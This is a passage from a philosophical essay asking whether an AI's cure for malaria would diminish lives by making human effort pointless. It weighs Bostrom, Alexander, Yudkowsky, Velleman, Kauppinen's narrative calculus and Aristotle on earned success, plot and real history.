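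The economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had offered no argument, and asked what the point was of "just hearing his wish lists". Yudkowsky answered that when the subject is what people want for its own sake, he can do little more than describe a future vividly and see whether they want it. That is fair, but it means people's reactions matter, and his own readers were divided. One of them, who hadn't read the Culture novels, asked to live in the society they describe.

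### Bostrom and the problem of purpose

*Deep Utopia* assumes that superintelligence arrived without disaster, that people used it well, and that nobody is left in need of rescue. Human labor is then obsolete, but Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as the shallow part of the problem. He thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, nature and conversation could handle it. The deep part is that effort becomes unnecessary even in private projects. Nobody has to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition the body during sleep and an AI can edit knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental".

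In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. They hold a life in shape, and without them people might become "contented pleasure blobs". He says purpose requires a worthwhile goal that takes effort over some time and draws on a person's abilities. A machine that offers a shortcut to every goal seems to remove that purpose.

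Bostrom's first remedy is to make the effort part of the goal. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she wants to hit it there herself with a club, so no machine can do it for her. People in a solved world could adopt any number of such goals, which he calls artificial purpose.

Some people will also want their efforts to matter to someone else. For them, Bostrom proposes what Arena Magazine lists as the "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you personally to do something. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* describes a version in which a friend pledges to be sad unless you climb Everest, and has technology alter her brain if she can't stay sad unaided. You can then rescue her by climbing. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it is hard to disagree, because the friend has invented a need so that you can meet it, as Euripides sent the heavy sea so that Athena would have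 someone to rescue.

Tradition and ritual are harder for machines to take over. Nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Such duties would survive any advance in technology, though they are not much to build a whole life on.

Bostrom also responds to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world. Bostrom concedes that people in a solved world would fail this test. But he says they could still love and appreciate what is good, probably better than anyone can today, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. Matthew Hammerton, who reviewed the book in 2024, was disappointed that Bostrom didn't defend this view of meaning against its rivals. Hammerton also wanted an account of how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure, because without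 one nobody can tell whether the exchange is worthwhile.

In the interview, Bostrom describes a puzzle about utopias. The present world seems plainly better without childhood leukemia, but if you keep adding improvements, the result eventually appeals to no one, like a face after too much plastic surgery. He suspects that our goals are tied to our present circumstances, so a very different life looks like somebody else's. If he is right, people's distaste for a solved world is no evidence against any single cure. It may not be good evidence against that world as a whole either, since unfamiliarity alone could cause it.

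### Alexander's test

Alexander's biggest complaint is that none of the fiction in Bostrom's book seems to take place in utopia, even though Bostrom asks whether people could find utopia satisfying as a story. The book's several pieces of fiction include one about a fox and one about a space heater that becomes superintelligent. Alexander thinks that being able to tell a story set in utopia is a fair test of the vision, and he isn't sure he could write one himself, about people "living lives which we (from the outside) recognize as happy and meaningful".

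Alexander considers pursuits such as weight lifting and religion and finds that greater knowledge would spoil them. Weight lifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and your regimen exactly what you would lift in two years, only a few people with the best genes would compete, and one of them would fall out of contention for missing a session to attend his mother's funeral. Vastly intelligent people might also find out which religion is true, and going to church would then be like doing one's taxes. The only idea Alexander likes without reservation is a passing suggestion of zones where no machine will save anybody.

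This is a better test than asking for an exciting plot, which would mostly measure how much readers enjoy other people's troubles. Alexander asks for lives that an outsider can recognize as good, as readers do with characters from very foreign times and places. But failing the test is weak evidence against utopia. Alexander says he boggles at imagining a world without limits, and a good life there may be possible but too unfamiliar for a writer to describe.

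The Culture books, which Banks published over twenty-five years, mostly support Alexander. *The Player of Games*, which Yudkowsky recommends reading first, is about a champion game player who is bored at home. The plot starts when he leaves for a cruel empire that uses a game to choose its ruler. Banks usually set his stories at the edges of the Culture, among people dealing with worse societies.

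None of this is an argument against curing malaria. Alexander's test applies to a world with no practical problems left, and a rescue that ended only disease and poverty would leave many others. Writers can easily tell stories about happy and meaningful lives without malaria, and most novels set in modern Europe are about people who never think about it.

### The rescue or the life afterward

Bostrom has since made clear that he welcomes rescue by machines. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that worked as intended to prevent most of those deaths.

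In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the chance that the machine kills everyone at once. Building it then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. If the machine added only 20 years, the limit would drop to about 33%. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. When he accounts for the time safety research takes, he often favors moving fast and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

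Who discovers the cures makes no difference in this model. Someone who accepts the deus ex machina objection could count the loss as a lower quality of life after the rescue. But even if every later year were half as good, the limit in the 1,400-year case would fall only from 97% to 94%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that he finds this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" because of the danger. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Yudkowsky's main concern is now also the danger that the rescue might fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes, however, that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, with genetically engineered geniuses helping the world through the change. The 2008 plan also had people grow smarter first, but the aim is now survival rather than keeping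 the leading role.

Yudkowsky's complaint in 2008, Bostrom's worry and Alexander's doubts are all about life after a successful rescue. Bonhoeffer objected to people who wait for a rescuer, not to the relief of suffering. Nietzsche comes nearest to objecting to the rescue itself, because he thought an earthly happy ending was the wrong thing to hope for. He would have said so whether an AI or a biologist had supplied it. Her complaint that the cure owes nothing to her is closest to Yudkowsky's about the children in Narnia, but Yudkowsky would have wanted malaria cured on the first day.

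## Is an earned success worth more than the same good from a windfall?

The biologist wanted malaria gone, and the AI has ended it. To show that she has lost anything, a defender of the objection has to argue that earning this success would have improved her life more than receiving it as a windfall. Several philosophers of well-being have argued for this. Their work is the best support for the objection, but the loss they describe is too small to justify its stronger versions.

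### Lives with equal totals

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* compares two lives to show that a life can be worth more or less than the sum of its moments. The first begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The second begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends with disasters and a miserable old age. Each good moment in the first life is matched by an equally good one in the second, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still call the first life better. In a footnote, he distinguishes his view from one that some readers attribute to Nietzsche, that literary considerations determine the value of a life.

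Velleman also says that nobody reads biographies as if a life's value were the sum of its well-being. If it were, a reader who had finished the chapters on fifteen happy years of childhood would already know a limit on how badly the life could turn out. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, answer a similar claim by pointing to the trouble parents take to give their children good childhoods. They seem right that those years count for something, since the parents of a girl who dies at fifteen can take comfort in the fact that she was happy.

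The comparison of rising and falling lives doesn't yet support the objection. If all that mattered was for things to get better, a rescue by AI would be excellent, since it would end malaria after thousands of years. The objection works only if it matters how the improvement came about.

Velleman discusses a closer case, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Slote, that compares two politicians. One spends his early career out of power, then wins office, does great good and dies in office at a decent old age. The other wins the same office in his youth and also does much good, but loses power while still young and never regains it. Slote thought most people would call the politician who succeeded late more fortunate, which he attributed to a preference for goods that come late in life.

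Velleman tests that explanation by imagining a politician who is told only that he will have ten years of success, and is asked whether he wants them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't care until he heard that the later decade would follow a slow climb and the earlier one would come before a fall. So people are reacting to how the success connects with the rest of the life, not to its date.

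The case of the politician who wins either an election or the lottery also holds the trend constant. His fortunes rise at the same time and by the same amount either way. The only difference is whether his years of work contributed to the rise.

Velleman also compares two lives in which you spend ten troubled years married to someone. In one, you divorce and at once remarry happily. In the other, the troubles lead to a happy marriage with the same person. Your days are equally good in both lives, but you regard the ten years as wasted if you divorced and as the foundation of your happiness if the marriage lasted. He thinks the life in which the bad years led to the happy marriage is better.

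Velleman adds an equally strong but idle wish to start afresh with someone else, so that the life in which the marriage lasted can't be better simply because you got what you wanted. Each life now fulfills one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which the effort paid off. This matters for the biologist because the AI gave her what she wanted, and she would have nothing to complain of if that were all that mattered.

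In the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), the philosopher Connie Rosati, discussing Velleman, says two events stand in a narrative relation if the later one can plausibly affect the meaning of the earlier one, by limiting how someone can truthfully judge it and which feelings about it are appropriate. For example, the biologist could truthfully say a year ago that her work might end malaria, but she can't say so now, even though nothing in her laboratory has changed.

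On Velleman's account, the cure changes how much the biologist's past days contribute to the value of her whole life, but a good afternoon at the microscope is no less good for her than it was then. He also thinks a person's options narrow with age. Almost any youth could be the start of a good life, but by middle age a person is working on the climax of "a story that is now determinate enough to be spoiled". After thirty years, the biologist has fewer good ways of going on than a student who joined the laboratory last month and can still do something else.

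Velleman's boldest suggestion is that perhaps no amount of pleasant living can make up for certain bad turns in a life's story. He supports this with our reluctance to judge a life by its childhood, and with the story of Solon, who refused to call the rich king Croesus happy before seeing how his life ended. Even if he is right, the suggestion is about what one person would trade within her own life, not about how to weigh the biologist's story against somebody else's child.

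### What a rising line is a sign of

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks why a life that goes uphill seems better than one that goes downhill. He argues that the upward slope is a sign of something valuable, usually that the person's long-term projects succeeded. He calls this signatory value, and says the slope has no value in itself.

He supports this with cases in which well-being rises or falls over time but no one is pursuing a project. Suppose you have a great time watching football on Friday, drink too much, feel awful on Saturday and recover a little on Sunday. Now suppose you spend Friday hung over, recover a little on Saturday and have the great time on Sunday. The weekend that improves is no better than the one that gets worse. In another case, two people spend their whole lives on machines that stimulate the brain's pleasure centers. One machine raises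 the pleasure twice a year, and the other lowers it on the same schedule. If both people get the same total pleasure, it is hard to see how the order could matter to either of them.

Dorsey also compares two real careers. John Riggins, an American football player, peaked at thirty-three, while Jack McKeon, a baseball manager, won the World Series in his seventies. McKeon's life kept improving for longer, but Dorsey doesn't think this is a reason to prefer it, because both men succeeded at what they had set out to do.

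Dorsey imagines a man who wanders by accident into a theater full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best college football player. Winning is good for him, but Dorsey thinks it is less good than the same win for a player who trained for years. The trophy is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in what came before it.

Dorsey's view supports the objection in a way that the comparison of rising and falling lives could not. Human welfare would rise steeply after the AI's cure, but for Dorsey a steep rise is only a sign that a project has succeeded, and in this case the biologist's project would not have succeeded.

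### Kauppinen's formula

Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to say exactly what makes a life story good for the person who lives it. He begins from the idea that stories are about agents who pursue goals over time. Each event in a life then has a narrative value, which he writes NV(*e*) and defines as the product of three factors. He writes the factors out in words, but with a letter for each the formula is:

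NV(*e*) = *I* × *V* × *D*

*I* is how much the event contributes to the person's present or later goals, and it is negative if the event hinders them. *V* is how worthwhile those goals are, apart from any story. Counting blades of grass has a low *V*, even if the person succeeds. *D* is how far the person deserves success, in a non-moral sense, because of what she has done using powers such as intelligence and self-control. The narrative value of a whole life is the sum of these products for every event from birth to death.

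Kauppinen therefore keeps the adding up that Velleman rejects. But he thinks an event's value can't be calculated from that event alone, because both its contribution and what the person deserves depend on what happens at other times.

Kauppinen explains desert with an example about growing rice. Suppose all you did was put out a sack of grain. Ducks spread it over the paddy, a neighbor's cows fertilized it and the rain watered it while you were off enjoying yourself. You get a crop, but Kauppinen says this success "contributes little to the value of your story". If rain saves two farmers' crops, it means more to the farmer who worked harder. Desert also makes bad luck worse. If a meteor hits your house when you are about to become the first to solve a math problem, it is worse for you if you worked as hard as you could than if you hardly tried.

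He then turns to two novelists invented by the philosopher Simon Keller. Bill publishes his novel and enjoys the fame and self-esteem that follow. Steve never finishes his, but wins the lottery, enjoys the same benefits and forgets about the book. Keller thinks Bill has the better life. Kauppinen finds the comparison too easy because Steve failed at what he was trying to do, so he supposes instead that both men wanted fame and self-esteem all along. Steve has now reached his goal by chance, and Bill's life is better only because he deserves his success more. The revised Steve closely resembles the biologist, who also has exactly what she was working for.

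### Three endings for the biologist

Kauppinen offers his formula as an aid to comparing lives and says there is no algorithm for filling in the factors. The numbers below are invented, and only their order and signs matter.

Suppose the end of malaria has a value of 10, and the contributions of everything that helps bring it about add up to 1.

Suppose the biologist's own vaccine ends malaria. Her work supplies 0.8 of the contribution, and colleagues and good luck supply the other 0.2. She owes the success mostly to her own powers, so her desert is 0.8. Her work is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the help and luck are worth 0.2 × 10 × 0.8 = 1.6, for a total of 8.

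Suppose instead that the AI's cure ends it. The AI contributes 1 and her work contributes 0. Since none of the success comes from her powers, her desert and the total are both 0.

Finally, suppose nobody ends malaria. Her vaccine is almost ready when the parasite changes and makes it useless. That setback has a contribution of −0.5, and her desert is still 0.8 because she had done so much to deserve success. The total is −0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = −4.

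| Ending | Her work's contribution | Other events' contribution | Desert | Narrative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own vaccine | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| The AI's cure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No cure, after the setback | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −4 |

The windfall neither adds value nor subtracts it. The biologist's story is worse than if her vaccine had worked, but better than if nothing had stopped the parasite.

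Her loss therefore depends on what would have happened without the AI. If her vaccine was a year from success, she lost 8. If it was going to fail, she lost nothing and avoided the −4. Let *p* be the chance that the vaccine would have worked, with the setback as the only alternative. Her expected narrative value without the AI is then 8*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than one third. A researcher whose chance of success was below one third should expect a better story from the AI's cure than from carrying on alone.

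The biologist has a zero in the desert column despite her thirty years of work because Kauppinen holds that desert falls as success depends more on events other than the person's actions. The hardworking farmer had planted the crop that the rain saved, but the biologist's work contributed nothing to the AI's cure. A generous judge might still give her 0.1 for trying, for a total of 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1. If desert measured only effort, hers would be 0.8 whoever found the cure, and the AI's cure would be worth 1 × 10 × 0.8 = 8 to her, the same as her own vaccine.

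The result also changes if her goal was to be the person who ended malaria. The AI's cure makes that goal impossible, as the meteor did for the mathematician, so its contribution is −1. But being the one to end malaria is worth far less than malaria ending. If it has a value of 1, the cure scores −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8. So a windfall can subtract from a story, but here it subtracts little, and only from someone who wanted the credit. The mathematicians who wept over OpenAI's proofs may have lost more, since finding the proof was much of what they wanted.

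Hersch and Weltman read the calculus more harshly, as implying that an athlete's painful training counts against her life if she loses the championship. As Kauppinen writes the formula, effort that neither helps nor hinders should score zero. But suppose each year of wasted work lowers the biologist's score by 0.1. Over thirty years, that subtracts 3 from each ending in which her work achieved nothing. She would still be better off with the AI's cure, at −3, than with the setback, at −7.

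The value of her story can also rise above zero later, because Kauppinen counts what an event contributes to goals that a person takes up afterward. Suppose the biologist uses what she knows about the parasite to explain why the AI's cure works. If the explanation has a value of 3, her past work contributes 0.4 to it and her desert is 0.7, that adds 0.84. The calculation reflects Velleman's point that learning something from a misfortune partly redeems it, which learning the same thing from an encyclopedia would not do.

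### Beauty, or hidden pleasure?

All of this depends on readers' reactions to invented lives, and the philosopher Fred Feldman doubts that those reactions are about welfare. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he defends a form of hedonism in which the sum of the pleasures and pains in a life determines how good it is for the person living it. He gives two explanations for why the rising life looks better.

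The first explanation is that readers add pleasure that isn't in the puzzle. The totals are supposed to be equal, but a reader imagines the man who rose looking back with satisfaction and the man who fell brooding, and so gives the rising life a higher total without noticing. The same thing could happen with the lottery, since it is natural to picture the elected politician as proud and the lottery winner as vaguely ashamed of his wasted years.

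Dorsey replies with a case that leaves out the feelings in question. He uses O. J. Simpson, the American football star whose public life collapsed when he stood trial for murder, and who later went to prison for another crime. Dorsey supposes that Simpson minds being in prison but doesn't care at all that he was once better off. Dorsey still thinks the fall makes Simpson's life worse. Keller's Steve also lacks these feelings, because he has forgotten his novel. These stipulations answer Feldman's point, but they describe people with unusual minds, and readers may reasonably become less confident in the verdict as the person gets stranger.

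Feldman's other explanation is that readers are responding to a kind of beauty. The rising life may be more excellent or more fitting as a spectacle, but that doesn't make it better for the man who lives it. If this is right, the biologist's loss is aesthetic, and the objection is at its weakest.

Kauppinen gives two answers to the challenge. First, even when he keeps the totals equal and considers only the person's own good, he would still want the rising life for someone he cares about, and people don't usually choose a friend's life for its beauty. Second, beauty and narrative value can differ. A life that goes from one success to the next may make a dull story, but it is no worse for the person living it, and other things being equal, people are better off without failure and hardship. His view therefore gives nobody a reason to let malaria continue just to make a better story.

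Asking what you would want for a friend is a good test, but part of what you want for her may be ability. A friend who wins an election has shown that she can persuade people and run a campaign, and those abilities will help her next year, whereas winning the lottery shows no ability that would help her later. To separate the value of earning the success from the value of the ability, we would have to imagine that she lost her talents the morning after the election, and it is much less obvious how to feel about that case. Studies of real lottery winners can't settle the question either, because they measure how winners feel and behave, and a winner might never notice the loss Velleman describes.

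Earned success probably has some extra value, despite Feldman's doubts. Many people would be troubled on a friend's behalf to learn that the friend's life's work had made no difference, even if the friend never found out. But part of the reaction to the lottery case likely comes from imagined shame, and part from admiration for a well-made story, so the remaining loss is smaller than intuition suggests.

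### Can single moments hold the value?

Hersch and Weltman defend a new version of the theory that a life is worth the sum of its moments. They agree that the old version leaves out some of what makes a life good. For example, a Nobel Prize winner might be too numb to enjoy the prize and too modest to think about it afterward, yet it seems to add a great deal to her life.

They respond that a person's well-being at a given time includes more than what she enjoys just then. It also has a retrospective part, which depends on how the present looks in light of her past, and an expectational part, which depends on what she expects, or could reasonably expect, from the future. Both parts count even when she isn't thinking about her past or future.

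An Academy Award won in 2005 can be worth more to an actor because he worked in obscurity from 1980 to 2004. Hersch and Weltman count this extra value from 2005 on, as part of the good of having won after such a wait. They agree with Velleman that an earned success can be worth more than the same success without the toil, but they disagree with him about the toil itself, which they think keeps the value it had at the time.

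Theorists disagree about whether this value belongs to single moments or only to the life as a whole, but Dorsey points out that they can rank lives in the same order either way. Hersch and Weltman's view, however, does change the ranking when an effort fails through bad luck. They compare effort to an investment, whose price depends on the returns people expect. It would be unreasonable to fire a banker over a sound investment that happened to fail. In the same way, an ant that stores food for the winter has done well even if a freak accident destroys the store.

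On this account, the biologist's thirty years of work were well spent because she had good reason to expect that it would help, and nothing an AI does later can change that. Here too, the windfall takes nothing away from her. She misses only the added well-being she would have had from the day her own vaccine succeeded.

However, the account has an odd result for people starting out now. Suppose a student begins work on a malaria vaccine after reading Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could soon defeat most diseases. If the forecast is reasonable, she has less reason to expect that her work will matter. On this account, the forecast therefore makes the work worth less to her from the first day, even if the AI never arrives to cure anyone.

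The comparison with investment also proves less than Hersch and Weltman want. It shows that nobody should blame the banker when a sensible investment fails. But the client has still lost their savings, and the question about the biologist is how her life has gone, not whether she chose well.

Hersch and Weltman discuss a case of Dorsey's. Albert, a physicist, dies a year before he can finish his life's research, and his student Joan completes it for his sake, using the tools and theory he left her. Hersch and Weltman say that Albert's life already had the benefit, because he had put in place everything that made her success likely. They accept that if some fluke had stopped Joan, Albert's life would have been no worse. They suggest that people who would have wanted her to succeed may want it for the sake of physics or of Joan. That is possible, but Joan was doing it for Albert, so if they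 are right, she was confused about her own reasons.

Their criticism of Kauppinen's desert factor is stronger. Kauppinen considers Fred and Greg, who train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred loves solitary practice, while Greg would rather be with his family. Kauppinen thinks Greg needs more willpower, so he deserves a medal more and gets more from winning it. Hersch and Weltman reply that Fred might be lazy or depressed and Greg dutiful by nature, so that Fred struggles more. They see no way to settle who deserves more except by stipulation. The same criticism applies to the biologist's 0.8, which might depend on how easily laboratory work came to her. The zero for the AI's cure is more secure, because by any measure her powers did not produce it.

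### Berg and the well-rounded life

Berg (2023), in *Do good lives make good stories?*, argues that people who organize their lives as stories tend to live worse, because they find it harder to change course and drift toward a single interest. She grants that narrative can matter on a smaller scale than a whole life.

One of her examples is Michael, a new middle-school science teacher who is deciding how to spend his free time. He could tutor high-school students or work in a soup kitchen, read bioethics or graphic novels, and join a chemistry club or play kickball. If he always picks the option that suits his story, he will spend every evening on something close to his job.

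Berg also compares Andy and Crystal. Andy starts on the docks, rises to lead the national longshoremen's union and helps to get a workers' rights bill through Congress. Crystal wants to try everything once. She works as a social worker, a barista and a car salesperson, plays the banjo, watches documentaries on one subject after another and has a series of relationships. Andy's life makes the more unified story, but Berg thinks Crystal's can be just as good for her, because it has the adventure and novelty that his lacks.

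In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives* (2024), Kauppinen concedes the point about Michael, that asking which choice would make the best story is a bad way to decide. But he argues that a theory of what makes lives good doesn't also have to be a method for making decisions, just as someone who thinks the best act is the one with the best results can advise people not to calculate results all day. He adds that his own theory favors a variety of projects, as long as they support one another.

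Kauppinen objects that Berg changes too many things at once in the case of Crystal. To test whether coherence matters, you have to hold the other goods equal. So he describes two Crystals with the same jobs and hobbies. Scattered Crystal takes nothing from one job to the next, while Coherent Crystal's time as a social worker helps her understand the customers in the café and, later, judge when not to push someone into buying a car. Kauppinen stipulates that Scattered Crystal does just as well at each job, perhaps because she has more talent, but he still thinks Coherent Crystal has the better life.

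The two cases differ in more ways than he intends. Scattered Crystal completely forgets each subject when she moves on, and her philosophy gives her no insight into art history. Coherent Crystal gets that insight. Understanding is good in itself, so a reader could prefer Coherent Crystal without caring about stories.

Kauppinen explains his verdict with the principle that, other things being equal, a success is better for you if it happens because of your earlier efforts. He calls this "Make the Past Serve the Future." The biologist's case requires just such a principle. But Kauppinen supports it with Velleman's case of the politician and the lottery, so it cannot independently support that case. Anyone unconvinced by the lottery case has little new reason to change their mind.

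Another of his principles is to avoid undoing the point of your own past efforts. He illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which a couple have slowly built up a family restaurant. A big company offers to buy it and turn it into a chain. The sale would make them financially secure, but they had worked to create an alternative to chain restaurants, so they refuse. The value of a story gives them a sensible reason to turn down a windfall. But the financial security they give up is their own, whereas refusing a malaria cure would harm the people who catch malaria.

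Despite their disagreement, Berg and Kauppinen both think a life with several worthwhile pursuits is better than a life with one, and Berg develops the case further in *The Well-Rounded Life* (2026). A windfall also hurts the single-minded person most. If the biologist has trained students, raised a family and sung in a choir for thirty years, the AI's cure leaves most of her life's projects unaffected.

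### People who did nothing to earn it

The farmer whose daughter survives malaria had no part in the search for a cure, and on the arguments so far she had nothing to lose. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow would say that she also benefits from the shape her life takes. He asks whether you would choose a year that begins with you lonely and unemployed and ends with you in love and in a good job, or the reverse. In both cases, you find or lose love and work by sheer luck. He prefers the year that improves, and thinks the improvement itself is good for you.

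Kauppinen answers that readers assume the person was looking for love and work all along, so the better year is also one in which a pursuit succeeds. This may well explain the preference, but it makes his theory harder to use against the AI's cure, because the biologist was looking for a cure all along too. If success by luck is enough to improve the year, the AI's cure should also benefit her to some degree.

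Kauppinen credits the philosopher Elizabeth Harman with a better comparison. One gay man lives through his society's change from excluding gay people to accepting them, and another lives through the reverse. Neither man does anything to cause the change. Kauppinen agrees that it seems better to live through the change to acceptance. He speculates that when people identify with a group, its successes and failures become part of their own life stories.

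This would give the farmer a stake in how malaria ended. If she identifies with humanity, and humanity had beaten the disease, some of that success would be hers. A defender of the objection could say that the AI's cure deprives her and everyone else of that success. But the man in Harman's example gains from a change he did nothing to bring about. He would have reason to be glad he lived to see acceptance even if a foreign government had imposed it on a country where nobody had campaigned for it, though he might wish his own people had won it.

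## Do rules for plots apply to real history?

Step 2 of the objection is that what makes a play worse also makes a real history worse. As a general rule, this is false. A play in which a family eats dinner, sleeps well and does the same the next day would bore its audience, but most families would be happy with a year of such days. The objection needs only the rule against the god from the machine to apply to real history, but its critics reply that it doesn't. They think regretting a cure because of how it entered the plot is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake for a doctor to regret that a patient's recovery lacked suspense.

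A contrived rescue can have four faults: it comes from the poet's laziness, the audience can't believe it, nothing earlier in the plot caused it, and it makes the characters' own efforts pointless. Real history has no poet or audience, so the first two faults can't occur in it.

### Faults that need a poet or an audience

Antiphanes thought tragedians who used the crane to bring in a god had skipped the hard part of their job. Nobody writes history's ending, so if an AI's cure ends malaria, no author has skipped the work of plotting how a biologist could find one first. Horace's exception for problems that need a god also works better in life than in the theater, because a playwright can invent a problem to justify bringing in a god, while real problems like malaria aren't invented to justify using an AI.

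The complaint that such endings are hard to believe doesn't carry over either, because a real event can't be too implausible to have happened. Aristotle makes this point in chapter 9 of the *Poetics*, where he explains why tragedians like to use the names of real people. We may doubt that something is possible until it happens, but whatever has happened is obviously possible. In 1928, a mold landed on a dish of bacteria that Alexander Fleming had left in his laboratory, which led to the discovery of penicillin. A novelist might cut that scene as too convenient, but patients don't refuse penicillin because of the coincidence. They should doubt an AI's malaria drug until trials show that it works, but after that its odd origin is no reason to doubt it.

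Aristotle's own complaint, that nothing in the plot caused the rescue, is harder to dismiss. But a play contains only what the poet puts in it, so someone who wonders why Medea's chariot came can't look for a cause outside the text. Real events can have causes outside the story being told about them. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs seems to come out of nowhere in a history of the dinosaurs, but a history of the solar system could explain it by its orbit. The AI's cure for malaria would have causes too, and would seem uncaused only in a history of malaria that left out computers.

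A defender of the objection could say that the cure still doesn't come from anything malaria researchers were doing. That may be true, but it isn't always a loss. Farmers don't cause the rain that ends a drought, and they don't think the year went worse because of that. A farmer who had spent the summer digging a well might have mixed feelings about the rain, but only because it made his work unnecessary.

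### Pointless effort

Effort can be pointless in real life as well as in fiction, because it is pointless whenever the outcome doesn't depend on it. People who feel sorry for William Shanks, for example, aren't judging his life as a plot. Shanks, who ran an English boarding school, spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873. He had gone wrong at the 528th, so the rest were worthless, but nobody noticed until the 1940s, some sixty years after his death. In 1949, an early computer produced more than 2,000 digits in about seventy hours, which would have made even a flawless version unnecessary.

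Of the four faults, this one has the strongest case for applying to real history. But the audience of the play about the mountain pass minds the earthquake because it has been imagining the soldiers as real people, who would mind if their fighting had made no difference. The play is worse because of something the audience already believed about life, so it isn't evidence that pointless effort is bad for a person. A defender of the objection has to show that from people's lives, as Velleman and Kauppinen tried to do.

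The audience may also feel that it has wasted its evening. A newspaper reader who had followed the biologist's trials for years might feel the same about the AI's cure, but her disappointment would probably soon pass.

### Aristotle on real life

Aristotle gives the comparison between plays and history little support. In chapter 9 of the *Poetics*, he says that Herodotus put into verse would still be history, because a historian relates what happened, such as what the Athenian general Alcibiades did or suffered. He ranks poetry, which follows probability, higher because it deals with what is universal. His rule against the machine applies only to poets. If a god really had come down on a crane, a historian would have to report it.

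In chapter 8 of the Poetics, Aristotle also denies that one man's life has the unity of a plot. Countless things happen to a man, and they don't add up to a single action, so a poet has to select from them. The history of a species contains far more events than one life, so by the same reasoning it doesn't have the unity of a plot either.

Aristotle does allow that some real events follow one another by probability, and he says that a poet who chooses them as his subject is still a poet. A defender of the objection could therefore say that some stretches of history are better constructed than others, and Aristotle would agree. But he gives no reason to think that people living in those periods are better off.

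Aristotle objects to a god settling the plot of *Medea*, but he is open to the idea that gods make people's lives better. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks whether people get happiness by learning, by habit, by divine providence or by chance. He says that if the gods give people anything, it is reasonable that they should give happiness, because it is the best of human things.

Aristotle doesn't commit himself to the view that the gods give people happiness, and leaves the question to another inquiry. He adds that if happiness comes from virtue and learning, it is still among the most godlike things, and nearly everyone could win it by study and care. He rejects the idea that it comes by chance, because leaving the greatest and noblest thing to chance "would be a very defective arrangement".

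A defender of the objection might use that remark, since Velleman's lottery winner got his good fortune by chance. But Aristotle contrasts chance with nature, art and other rational causes, and by art he means any skilled making, including shipbuilding and medicine. People who build an AI to cure diseases are practicing an art, and their cure owes no more to chance than the biologist's vaccine would have. Chance would matter if nobody could tell in advance whether the machine would cure people or kill them, but that reason to fear the machine has nothing to do with plots.

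The biologist gets more support from Aristotle's definition of happiness as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. It is hard to see how a god or a machine could give a person her own activity. Aristotle compares happiness to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete and not to the strongest or most beautiful people present. By that standard, the AI cannot give the biologist the life of someone who ended malaria.

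But Aristotle also thinks happiness needs other goods, some as conditions and some as tools. He says, for example, that someone whose good children have died is unlikely to be happy. A cure for malaria therefore gives the farmer one of the things her happiness depends on and leaves the rest to her. Aristotle also doesn't think a disappointment like the biologist's would ruin a good life. He says good people make the best of what happens to them, as a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the hides he has.

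### The best story and the best life

Yudkowsky complained that the Minds had taken the leading role in the Culture, but he also argued against judging lives as stories. In *Serious Stories*, on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls that as a child he couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters, just as he wanted them to go in life. Books on writing taught him otherwise. One author said that stories are about people's pain, and another that "every scene must end in disaster". Yudkowsky concludes that the best story and the best life "will be produced by different criteria". He asks readers when assassins last shot at them, and whether their lives seem emptier without such danger.

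If he is right, anyone who judged the end of malaria by the rules of fiction would have to object to much more than how the cure arrived. By those rules, the cure should also fail in its last trial, and the story would be better if the patient were the biologist's own child.

But Yudkowsky also has a doubt. When he was younger, he pictured a benevolent AI as a safe genie, and he accepted that it would mean the end of all stories, since people would wish their problems away. He later decided that even a safe genie wasn't a good idea. Looking back, he thinks he could have taken his failure to imagine a single story worth reading about a world with such a genie as a warning that he wouldn't want to live there.

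He supports this with fiction by beginners and by authors who have become too old or too successful, in which the hero defeats the villain with a snap of the fingers or the villain apologizes before the final battle. He compares reading such a story to hearing a fingernail scrape a blackboard, and wonders whether a life in which everything went right would feel the same. An AI that cures malaria within a year would be close to the first kind of ending.

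Yudkowsky suggests several explanations without choosing one. Stories may need striving rather than pain, which he thinks someone could test. The scraping feeling may be a pointless bug that people could edit out of their brains. Or the great stories might be tragedies because it is far easier to hurt someone badly than to make them feel equally good, so happiness "can't shout loud enough" to reach a reader. If that last explanation is correct, a lack of good stories about a future comes from how readers respond and isn't a reason to avoid living in that future.

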